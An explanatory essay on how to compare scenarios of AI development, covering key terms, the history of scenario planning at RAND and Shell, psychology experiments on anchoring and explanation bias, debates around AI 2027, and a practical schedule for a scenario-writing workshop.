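# Comparing scenarios of AI development: how realistic they are and where they differ

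## What a scenario of AI development is and what comparing scenarios involves

A scenario of artificial intelligence (AI) development is a concrete account of how events involving AI could unfold from the present, in order and preferably with dates. Armies, oil companies and governments have used other kinds of scenarios since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to prepare for events they could not predict. Some AI researchers now write scenarios as predictions, which range from machines far beyond human ability within a few years to a change as slow as the spread of electricity. Comparing scenarios means finding the assumptions on which they differ and asking which of those assumptions the evidence supports.

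Two invented scenarios for 2027 to 2031 serve as an example. The first is called Fast Research. In autumn 2027, the AI systems at one leading company choose, run and interpret most of the company's experiments, while its human researchers set goals and review results. During 2028, the company makes as much progress every two months as it made in all of 2026. By the middle of 2029, its best systems outdo the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Few outsiders have used them, and most offices, hospitals and factories look much as they did in 2027. The government learns the full extent of the change in 2030 and spends the next year deciding who may use the systems and for what.

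In the second scenario, Slow Spread, AI systems also take over most of the research at the leading companies by the end of 2028. The pace of progress hardly changes, because testing each new idea still requires scarce chips and experiments that last weeks. Elsewhere, hospitals wait for regulators, insurers argue about who pays for mistakes, and firms buy AI tools long before they reorganise any work around them. In 2031, nearly every large firm uses AI daily, productivity grows slightly faster than in 2026, and companies still need people for much of their intellectual work.

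People who disagree about which of these scenarios is right tend to defend one as a whole, and most news fits somewhere in either. It helps to split the disagreement into at least four smaller questions: (1) when will AI systems do most of the work of AI research; (2) will research then go much faster, or will chips and slow experiments hold it back; (3) will companies release their best systems or keep them inside; and (4) how long will firms and public bodies take to change their work once good tools exist? The two scenarios are about a year apart on (1). They hardly differ on (4), despite the second one's name, since the offices of 2029 look much the same in both. Most of the disagreement is about (2), where people can look for evidence, such as whether laboratories that hand more research to AI improve their models any faster. That evidence may still be hard to interpret. Sarma, Bhatt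 and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, point out that more automation might be merely what it takes to keep up the present pace.

### The terms

Each answer to one of those four questions is a component assumption, a claim that a scenario depends on and that a reader can judge separately. Each question is a dimension, and every scenario in a set must include an answer to it. For example, "How fast does AI spread through the economy?" is a dimension, and "over several decades" is an assumption about it. Realism is how well a scenario and its parts fit what the evidence gives reason to expect. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim.

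A crux is an assumption or a future observation that would substantially change someone's conclusion if it turned out the other way. Cruxes differ between people. Question (2) is probably a crux for someone who fears Fast Research because of its speed, but not for someone who expects governments to halt such a project in 2028 whatever its pace. Sarma and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly, for empirical questions whose answers lead to different dates for advanced AI. Their three cruxes are whether larger versions of current systems will suffice, how fast capabilities grow after AI reaches human level, and how fast the economy absorbs them.

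Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary in how much they require. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work", while a stricter definition in the RAND review requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

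Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI R&D automation means AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This happens in both invented scenarios, with different results.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People describe it as fast or slow, but they measure it in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would bring faster economic growth than any on record, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may expect very different things.

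Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use after it first exists. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These figures measure different things, since opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct.

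### Scenarios, forecasts, models and fiction

A scenario forecast is a scenario written as its author's best guess at what will happen, rather than to entertain, warn or recommend, though it may look exactly like a short story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained how forecasts differ from fiction to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025). Kokotajlo said that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A forecaster tries to guess what will happen by doing research and extrapolating trends. Kokotajlo had seen both approaches at a workshop where everyone received the same task. Some participants wrote a timeline that started in the present and attached dates to events, while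 others invented a character with an AI husband and described a day in that person's life in 2035.

On this account, a scenario differs from fiction in its author's aim and effort, which a reader cannot see. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, though according to Kokotajlo the events remained the team's best guess. Dates and checkable events are a better sign of the author's aim than style is, because they can turn out to be wrong. Fiction can still be a useful guide, although its author does not claim that the sequence of events is likely. Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with exploring cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed, and think narrative may help most with breaks from a trend, where extrapolation fails.

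"Best guess" can also mean either a modal scenario, which follows the author's single most likely path, or a median scenario, in which the key event falls at the author's midpoint date. Suppose an author gives 2028 a 15 percent chance of being the year AI R&D is automated, more than any other year, but thinks automation is equally likely to come before or after the middle of 2031. A modal scenario might well place it in 2028, while a median scenario would place it in 2031. Both honestly reflect the author's views, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the author's expectations by three years.

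A probability forecast attaches a number to one well-defined claim, e.g. a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2032. It shows how confident its author is, and anyone can score the author's record once there are enough such forecasts. But it doesn't describe the path, so two people can agree on 30 percent while imagining different routes. A scenario describes the path in detail but doesn't, by itself, show how confident its author is. Kokotajlo conceded to Sun that every added claim makes a scenario less likely and that the chance of *AI 2027* coming true exactly as written is extremely small. He regards it as one branch of a tree, and hopes that if more people wrote down other branches, readers would stop treating any one of them as certain. A contest his team held for this purpose drew about 15 entries, most of them poor.

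Quantitative models compute results from stated inputs. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model estimates a range of probable durations for the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it. It uses assumptions about how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. Anyone can change an input and see how the result changes, which is hardly possible with a story. However, the inputs are guesses, and Sarma and colleagues find that the results depend largely on assumptions about the speed of automation.

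Unlike modellers, scenario writers must also specify things for which nobody has a usable estimate. *AI 2027* needed a winner for the 2028 US presidential election and used Vice President Vance; Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had no wish to argue for that choice. The election result is therefore a detail rather than a component assumption, and criticism of it would show nothing about the rest of the scenario. In practice, forecasters often combine the two forms by building a model first and then writing a scenario around the dates it gives.

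### From RAND and Shell to AI

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace the word to the theatre. In the Italian commedia dell'arte, a scenario covered the plot, the props and instructions for the people behind the scenes. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, borrowed the word for hypothetical stories about war. By one account, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because he found the newer word "screenplay" not dignified enough. According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn was already telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Historians of scenario planning date its beginnings at RAND to either the 1950s or the 1960s, probably because they differ on how much method a story needs to count as planning.

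Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described these stories as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. To critics who found them divorced from reality, Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". Kahn valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, because history is likely to produce events that most observers would have found implausible. The same warning applies to ranking scenarios by realism. Events that look unrealistic on present evidence sometimes happen, so a low rank is not a reason to discard a scenario.

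The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the approach into business, as Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios*. Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, built four scenarios by combining two open questions, whether France would liberalise its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful. The scenarios were of little use because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting advice. The work improved when the planners began to separate what was still uncertain from what past events had already settled. Wack illustrates this with heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain can say that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares several days later. To apply this idea to oil, the planners studied each producing country's interests. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the later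 1970s under every scenario, so the planners concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and try to raise prices. Shell began trying scenario planning in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973.

Wack thought that better forecasting techniques would not help, because too many forces work against getting the forecast right, and that managers should make uncertainty part of their reasoning. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) also says that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future". Management writers nonetheless based its reputation largely on the 1973 oil price shock, which Wack said the 1972 scenarios had allowed Shell to foresee. The historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, treats that story as mythology. It presents the exercises as partly a means of influence, which Shell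 used to answer claims that oil was a limited resource and to alert British and American policymakers to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. The Shell case therefore provides little evidence that scenarios predict well, but it is fair evidence that an organisation's interests can shape which futures it chooses to describe.

Planners in this tradition still write several scenarios. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say that planners usually produce a small set of contrasting scenarios, and present the method as a way to manage uncertainty without trying to predict. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) contains three scenarios, Surge, Archipelagos and Horizon. Surge depends on the growth of AI. Surge and Archipelagos are exploratory, meaning that the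 planners fixed no outcome in advance. Horizon is normative. The planners assumed that society pursues the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and worked out how that might happen.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposes using scenarios, rather than a single roadmap, to map paths to human-level AI (HLAI). It describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 specialists tried to agree on one roadmap. They agreed on very little, since each tended to favour the roadmap that suited their own research, and they ended with a loose map of milestones. One of the methods the paper proposes links 30 to 50 small scenarios in a network, but simpler scenarios caught on. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year best guess, grew out of a workshop on short AI stories. *AI 2027* followed in April 2025, within two weeks of *AI as Normal Technology*,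 an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly.

Presenting a single best guess breaks with the older practice. The common definition that Spaniol and Rowland assembled from more than 400 earlier ones requires scenarios to exist in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another. A lone scenario forecast does not meet that condition, but several forecasts by people who disagree do. They also have an advantage over a set from one planning office, because each has an author who believes it. The main possible objection to a scenario forecast is that events will probably go otherwise, but this is no objection to Horizon. Anyone comparing scenarios for realism therefore needs to ask first what each author meant to do. Some planners decline on principle to say how likely their scenarios are.

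A group can compare scenarios in seven steps. Each participant first writes a scenario alone, with everyone covering the same years. The participants then read one another's scenarios and ask questions until they agree on what each author is claiming, including what the author means by AGI. Next they draw up a table with a row for every dimension, which shows both differences and gaps (Fast Research, for instance, has nothing about insurers). To find the cruxes among the differences, they ask each person which answers would change their conclusion. They test those assumptions against trends, past cases and specialists' knowledge. They weigh the scenarios as wholes only after this, and do so carefully because the parts depend on one another. Finally, they write down which events, by which dates, would count for or against each scenario, and return to the list as the dates pass.

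## Why write out the alternatives before debating them

Writing out scenarios before debating how fast AI will change the world takes each participant hours or weeks, but there are four arguments for doing it. First, writing exposes gaps in people's views that abstract talk hides. Second, it keeps the first speaker from setting the terms of the debate. Third, several written scenarios weaken the false certainty that a single one gives. Fourth, critics who must offer a rival account take the same risk of being wrong as the people they criticise. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on the second and third arguments, but support for the first and fourth comes mostly from people who write scenarios.

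### Gaps that writing exposes

For *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. In most stories, he argued, the writer picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. Working forwards, he had to keep asking what would really happen next, which he said made it painfully obvious how little he knew. At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

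He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory giving the size of the world economy in every year until AI progress exploded. Shlegeris could not produce a consistent one himself, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. He complained, "I don't know how to write even one of those." People can defend a slow takeoff in conversation for years without noticing that they can't write a consistent trajectory for it.

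A slow-takeoff scenario may be hard to write because the idea is incoherent, or only because it covers more years, in which firms, voters and governments have time to react. If the second explanation is right, writing exercises favour fast scenarios for a reason unrelated to how likely they are. A gap in a scenario is therefore worth investigating, but it is only weak evidence against the scenario.

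In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gives examples of what he learned while working on scenarios. Writing the 2021 scenario made him consider what would follow once everyone talked to chatbots. People would ask the chatbots about their feelings, companies might train them to give dull answers, and users would then demand more personality. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for safety rules. Another idea came from war games that the *AI 2027* team played between stretches of writing. Players had advanced AI build reliable lie detectors, which let two governments question each other's leaders daily about treaty violations and let a president test officials for loyalty. These examples are one author's recollections, and the last came from playing rather than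 writing, so they don't show that people who write scenarios forecast better than people who don't.

### The first speaker

If a meeting opens with a confident account of Fast Research, the group will probably spend the hour debating whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or a little later, and someone who thinks hospitals and insurers matter more may never get to say so. Psychologists call a first figure that pulls later estimates towards it an anchor. Anchors affect experts too, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found, in a real-world setting, that experts were less affected when they listed arguments against the anchor.

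The remedy had a smaller effect in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), an experiment on how people rate suppliers. Participants who had seen a high anchor put the likelihood of using the same supplier again at 73.5 percent on average, against 68.2 percent for those who had also considered the opposite. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions, and some other ratings didn't change detectably.

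If arguing against an anchor helps only a little, it is probably better to form a view before encountering one, and writing in private first is an easy way to do that. This helps only partly, because many people who would join such a group have already read *AI 2027* and will have its dates in mind. Neither experiment compared writing first with talking first, so this argument is an inference from how anchors work.

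### Explaining more than one outcome

A chair may reduce bias more by prompting people to consider the opposite possibility than by asking them to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) compared these approaches in two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Considering the opposite might mean asking, for example, whether a study would seem as convincing if it had reached the other conclusion. This corrected people's judgments more than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

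The result concerns how evenly people read evidence, and it does not show that debates drive people apart. In an earlier experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two opposing studies and then said that their views had become more extreme. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later researchers also found this when people reported their own change in views, but not when the researchers measured attitudes before and after. If anything, measured attitudes moved towards the middle.

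*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the experiment closest to writing out the alternatives before debating them. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that they were right. Before choosing, some had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rate the strength of each. This made them less overconfident. But quiz questions have known answers, so someone who has answered hundreds of them has some idea of how often they are right, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting the arrival of AGI. The participants in this line of research also differ from AI forecasters. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, most of the evidence comes from students in laboratories, with some studies of managers and police officers.

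When people explain how an outcome might come about, they start to think it more likely, even though they know it is hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation bias. An author who spends a week explaining Fast Research alone may well become more convinced of it than the evidence warrants. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites earlier work in which the added confidence was still there a week later, and reports three experiments on whether explaining a second outcome as well reduces the bias.

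In the first, 307 students read about two fire fighters, one successful and one not, and how each had answered a test of preference for risky or cautious actions. The answers showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters, why they might make worse ones, or why it might not matter. Others explained two of these in turn, and some explained nothing. All of them then estimated the relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2, those who explained only a positive relationship averaged 10.1, and those who explained only a negative one averaged 5.9. The six groups that explained two relationships all averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, about the same as students who explained nothing.

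So the second explanation undid the effect of the first, but it did not make students more accurate than those who explained nothing. The case histories contained no correlation, yet students who explained nothing put it at 0.32, and those who explained two relationships put it between 0.26 and 0.33. On this evidence, writing alternatives mostly repairs a harm that writing one scenario causes. This repair is useful because most people interested in AI, unlike the students who explained nothing, have spent years explaining one favourite future to themselves and their friends.

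In the second experiment, 548 students considered an upcoming football game between two invented high schools. Some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team, and even they ended up only about as confident in that team as students who had explained nothing. But they still recalled more of the facts that favoured the team they had written about. A group that writes only variations on one future might therefore become less certain of it and still overlook much of the evidence against it.

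The third experiment is the most like a scenario exercise, because its participants knew the subject and considered a real event with several possible outcomes. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball followers read scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the American major leagues. All but a comparison group explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and most then explained how another team might.

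| What participants explained | Estimated chance that the Expos finish first | Average predicted finish of the Philadelphia Phillies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

After people explained why the Expos might win, their estimate of that chance rose by 23 percentage points. Explaining a win by a plausible rival afterwards removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a Marlins win hardly reduced it, because the Marlins were a brand-new team that nobody expected to win. In other experiments, adding obviously weak alternatives made the favourite seem likelier when people judged in words or placed bets, though not when they gave numbers. A rival scenario therefore has to be one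 that the group takes seriously. If the believers in Fast Research write a weak version of Slow Spread just to refute it, they may become more confident in their own scenario.

In the table, people who explained wins by the Expos and the Cardinals, or by the Expos and the Cubs, also raised their estimate of the Phillies' chances, although they had written nothing about them. This is roughly the opposite of what happens if a small set of written scenarios crowds out the futures nobody wrote, which is a common worry (such exercises can also inflate the probability of what they describe). The Phillies did go on to win, but they were already leading the division, and everyone had a complete list of the teams. Because nobody has a complete list of AI futures, a group considering Fast Research and Slow Spread could easily forget a war over chip factories or a long slump in investment. It should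 therefore set aside some probability for "none of these" from the start.

People may also grow attached to the scenarios they write, and the experiments are less reassuring about this because the participants had no reputation at stake. The participants also wrote both explanations themselves. In a group, each person usually writes one scenario and reads the rest, and reading a colleague's scenario may have much less effect than having to work it out. A group would come closer to the experiments if each member also wrote a second, shorter scenario about a future they find plausible but don't expect. Knowledge of the subject may offer some protection, since the baseball followers who knew more about the game raised their estimates less after explaining an Expos win.

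### Groups that argue from rival plans

Management researchers have compared three procedures in whole groups, mostly on questions of business strategy. In dialectical inquiry, one part of the group makes a plan and states its assumptions, another part builds a counter-plan on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. In devil's advocacy, critics attack the plan but needn't offer one of their own. In the consensus approach, members talk until they agree.

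In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared two forms of structured conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, with consensus. Groups using either form made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. To explain why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, examined how groups use their members' abilities. The conflict groups produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than the average of their own members, but the consensus groups did not, which suggests that talking towards agreement wasted some of what the better members knew. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers and found that structured conflict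 led them to re-examine their own assumptions more than consensus did.

Whether the critics need a counter-plan is much less certain. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve on relying on experts without any conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer over their plans. The management scholar Richard Cosier suggested that a group might get the benefits of examining its assumptions without specifying an alternative.

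These studies support organised disagreement over a search for agreement. They judged the quality of plans, not whether a forecast came true years later, and they do not show that a written rival works better than a good critic. The better argument for written rivals is that they help the group work out what evidence to look for. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe a method that the scientist John Platt called strong inference, in which researchers first generate plausible alternatives and then look for data that tell them apart. A devil's advocate can say that Fast Research underrates the shortage of chips. Slow Spread also describes what happens if the shortage becomes a serious constraint, so the group can look for evidence that fits one scenario and not the other.

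### Whether critics owe a scenario of their own

Kokotajlo expected real events to diverge quickly from his 2021 scenario. He asked anyone who counted this against his judgment to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was about as detailed and more accurate. He told Sun that people who never write their views down can't be held to them later, and that more writing would help distinguish people who understand AI from people who only think they do. This is a reasonable rule for comparing track records, because a critic who only calls 2029 absurd has said very little that could later prove wrong.

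The rule is harder to defend as a condition for being heard. It was debated on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, in a thread on how to treat users who criticise often and write little of their own. One participant argued that in fields where claims are hard to check, criticism takes much less effort to write than to assess, so a critic's own constructive work is useful evidence that the critic deserves an answer. Another objected to asking people for whole scenarios when they only want to criticise one aspect, and gave as an example a comment by Kokotajlo under a response to *AI 2027* written by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In support, the same participant cited the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who had shown that the *AI 2027* team had too much freedom in choosing which curve to fit to its data. Critics can make that point without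 writing an alternative scenario, and even a small extra burden might keep useful critics away.

The defenders replied that detailed accounts of the future are scarce and valuable, and that the person who has done most of this work has the best right to ask others for some. They saw no sign that such requests had reduced criticism. One compared Kokotajlo to someone who finally redecorates a neglected common room and, when people complain, invites them to paint the rest. Another commenter answered that someone allergic to the new potted plants can validly complain without painting anything. The defender partly conceded this, and agreed that someone who thinks detailed stories don't help at all is in a different position. Someone else doubted that pressure produces more scenarios, since people who expect to be pressed into writing one may leave.

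Writing out a scenario takes a lot of work. Kokotajlo estimates that *What 2026 Looks Like* took him about two months half-time, and that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year nearly full-time. The thin response to his team's scenario contest suggests that asking people to write scenarios, even with some encouragement, doesn't bring in many good ones.

Some people decline to write scenarios because they distrust the form. In the comments on L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), an essay about who would hold power once AI replaces human labour, one commenter expected AIs to become full members of society, and another asked for a detailed scenario of how that would happen. The first saw the future as a cloud of possibilities and worried that describing a single path would suggest confidence they didn't have. The second replied that a scenario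 needn't express confidence, that people think better about a specific story, and that writing one can reveal an implausible assumption. They disagreed mainly about how society would react to AI, and the second commenter thought a scenario would show where their views differed. The second commenter admitted that it would help little with their technical disagreements, such as whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could produce runaway progress.

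Whether a critic should offer an alternative seems to depend on what they claim. Someone who finds a fault in a curve has shown that an argument fails, and doesn't need a forecast to do that. But someone who says the whole outcome is unrealistic is making a forecast, and it is fair to ask them what it is. Their answer can be short. For example, a critic who thinks slow experiments will hold back Fast Research can rewrite its account of 2028 in a paragraph and leave the rest unchanged. Participants in a comparison have agreed to write before they meet, so the group can expect a whole scenario from each of them, while still accepting a correction to a single step from anyone.

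## How to run the exercise

Writing a scenario of AI development has taken some people 90 minutes and others more than half a year. Usually someone writes a draft, other people question it, and the author revises it. Before the writing starts, the organiser has to make decisions such as whether participants should predict what will happen or recommend what should happen, and how many years they should cover. Many failures come from leaving such decisions to each participant.

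### Formats that groups have tried

The simplest format comes from AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to a two-day online event in June 2021 to write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of one another's, then revise and repeat. Participants didn't need literary skill or realistic views at the start, and they could come just to criticise. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) made this a standing method, in which writers keep revising until criticisms of realism subside. But criticism can also subside because the critics get tired or because the writer has removed everything surprising. Writers who expect a surprising event should keep it and add a sentence explaining why they expect it.

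The Scenario Forecasting Workshop, whose organisers published its materials in March 2024, had more structure. It drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and a 2023 written debate about AI timelines. In the first session, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, groups of three read, discussed and revised their scenarios. Each reader also assumed that events had followed a colleague's scenario up to a certain stage, then gave a median date for superintelligence, the probability that humanity would lose power over its future, and the probability that things would go well. The third session was for freer discussion and more revision. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, though they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers thought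 a workshop with much more writing and less discussion might be better.

A student group at Harvard tried a variant with two hours of reading and discussion, followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and talk in small groups. The students dropped the probabilities, which the organisers considered an improvement, and instead forecast how AI systems would score on seven benchmarks (standard tests of ability) at the end of January 2025. Seven proved too many for the time, and in hindsight the organisers would have kept about three: GPQA, a set of hard science questions; SWE-bench, a set of real software problems; and a ranking of chatbots by users' votes. A group can check such forecasts within a year or so. They reveal little about hospitals or insurers, however, so they test only part of a scenario. A group should choose benchmarks on which scores can still rise a good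 deal.

Organisers ran a 90-minute version of the exercise at The Curve, an AI conference, in late 2024. Participants described the run-up to the first AGI and what followed. One of them published the result and warned that a close reader would probably find at least one thing that made no sense.

*AI 2027* took far more work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, the war games mentioned earlier. A game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, according to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says the team considered turning one game into the scenario but in the end only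 took ideas from the games. More than 100 people commented on the draft of December 2024, and the team spent the next few months working through their comments.

The games make players respond to one another's incentives, which a single author easily overlooks. But each game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The games can suggest what might follow from these premises, but they can't show whether the premises are realistic. A group with only a day can skip the games and still write in chronological order and ask outsiders for written comments, as the team did.

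### What to settle before anyone writes

The organiser should first say whether participants are to write forecasts or recommendations. For a group that wants to compare realism, forecasts are the better default, because then every participant answers the same question. Recommendations suit a group choosing between policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they work, and gives an example from the team's own drafting. The team wanted its scenario to have the US and China agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. While writing, it noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology.

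The organiser also has to rule out fiction, which Kokotajlo remembers some people writing at the AI Impacts workshop. The invitation to write "vignettes" probably encouraged this. A draft has become fiction if it opens on a day in 2035 and nothing connects that day with the present. Telling participants to start from the present day, date the events, and write what they think will happen prevents most of this. The organiser can then check everyone's first paragraph after 20 minutes, while it is still easy to start again.

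Forecasters also need to know whether to write a median or a modal scenario. *AI 2027* carries a note, added in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been its modal year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later. People who write step by step tend to produce modal scenarios, because they keep choosing the most likely next event. This probably makes their scenarios too fast, because any particular delay, such as a war or a failed product, is unlikely, but at least one delay is quite likely. A median scenario allows for this, but the author has to invent a particular delay. Either kind will do if everyone writes the same one and puts their median dates for the main events at the top of the page.

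A third option is to use deliberately varied scenarios that nobody has to believe. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on such a set from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other, such as whether AI agents make AI research at least three times as fast. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

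This method can turn up futures that nobody in the room had thought of, but the staff's own opinions come back in when they filter the results. For example, they discarded arms races between the US and China in which AI had not yet automated AI research, although two governments might well race because they expect that to happen. They also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because they considered these futures unlikely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), has a similar aim. It contains five scenarios built from six uncertainties, and leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. Sets like these are useful for planning but a poor basis for judging which future is most realistic.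 A group whose members all expect much the same future may still need such a set, if only to find out what it has ignored.

Scenarios can end at an event or at a date. The March 2024 workshop ended them at superintelligence, which suits people who expect it soon. Someone who believes in Slow Spread would have to cover several decades in an afternoon or describe an event they don't expect. With a fixed end date, say December 2031, everyone covers the same years. But the most important event in a slow scenario may come later, so each author should add a paragraph on what happens after 2031.

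Four or five stages are enough for a day's work. A stage is too vague if two strangers with access to a newspaper archive could not agree whether it had happened. "AI transforms science" fails this test, while "by June 2029, AI systems design most of the experiments at one of the three largest AI companies, by that company's own account" passes. Scenarios often become vague towards the end, where the author is least sure. In his interview with Sun, Kokotajlo complained about a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The post named events for 2025, 2026 and 2027, then described how wonderful everything would be. It had much less on how to make the AI safe or who would control it.

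The amount of reading limits the size of the group. If 12 people write three pages each, everyone has to read 33 pages before the discussion can start, but only six if they split into groups of three. A UK government facilitation worksheet allows up to 20 people in one discussion, or 15 online, but there the participants all work on the same set of scenarios. When each person writes their own scenario, 9 to 12 people in groups of three seems about right. That is enough for a range of views, and one organiser can still read everything.

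### From silent writing to revision

The schedule below combines the formats above and takes six and a half hours, not counting breaks. Nobody seems to have compared different schedules, so the timings are estimates.

| Step | Time | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20 minutes | Ask about the task, the definitions and the years to cover |
| Silent writing | 2½ hours | Write one scenario in four or five dated stages, with median dates at the top |
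| Reading | 1 hour | Read two colleagues' scenarios closely and skim the rest; write down questions |
| Clarification | 30 minutes | Answer questions about meaning and reword unclear stages |
| First credences | 15 minutes | Write down a few probabilities or dates privately |
| Criticism | 1 hour | Challenge the implausible parts in groups of three |
| Revision | 45 minutes | Amend the scenario and keep the first draft |
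| Second credences | 10 minutes | Answer the same questions again |

A list of prompts helps people who get stuck during the silent writing. The template from The Curve included questions about how developers would train the first AGI, who would learn of it soon afterwards, whether anyone would steal it, and how much it would speed up AI research. These are good questions, but the people who wrote them expect something like Fast Research, and a participant who follows them may never mention customers or regulators. An organiser can correct for this by asking someone from each side to write half of the prompts.

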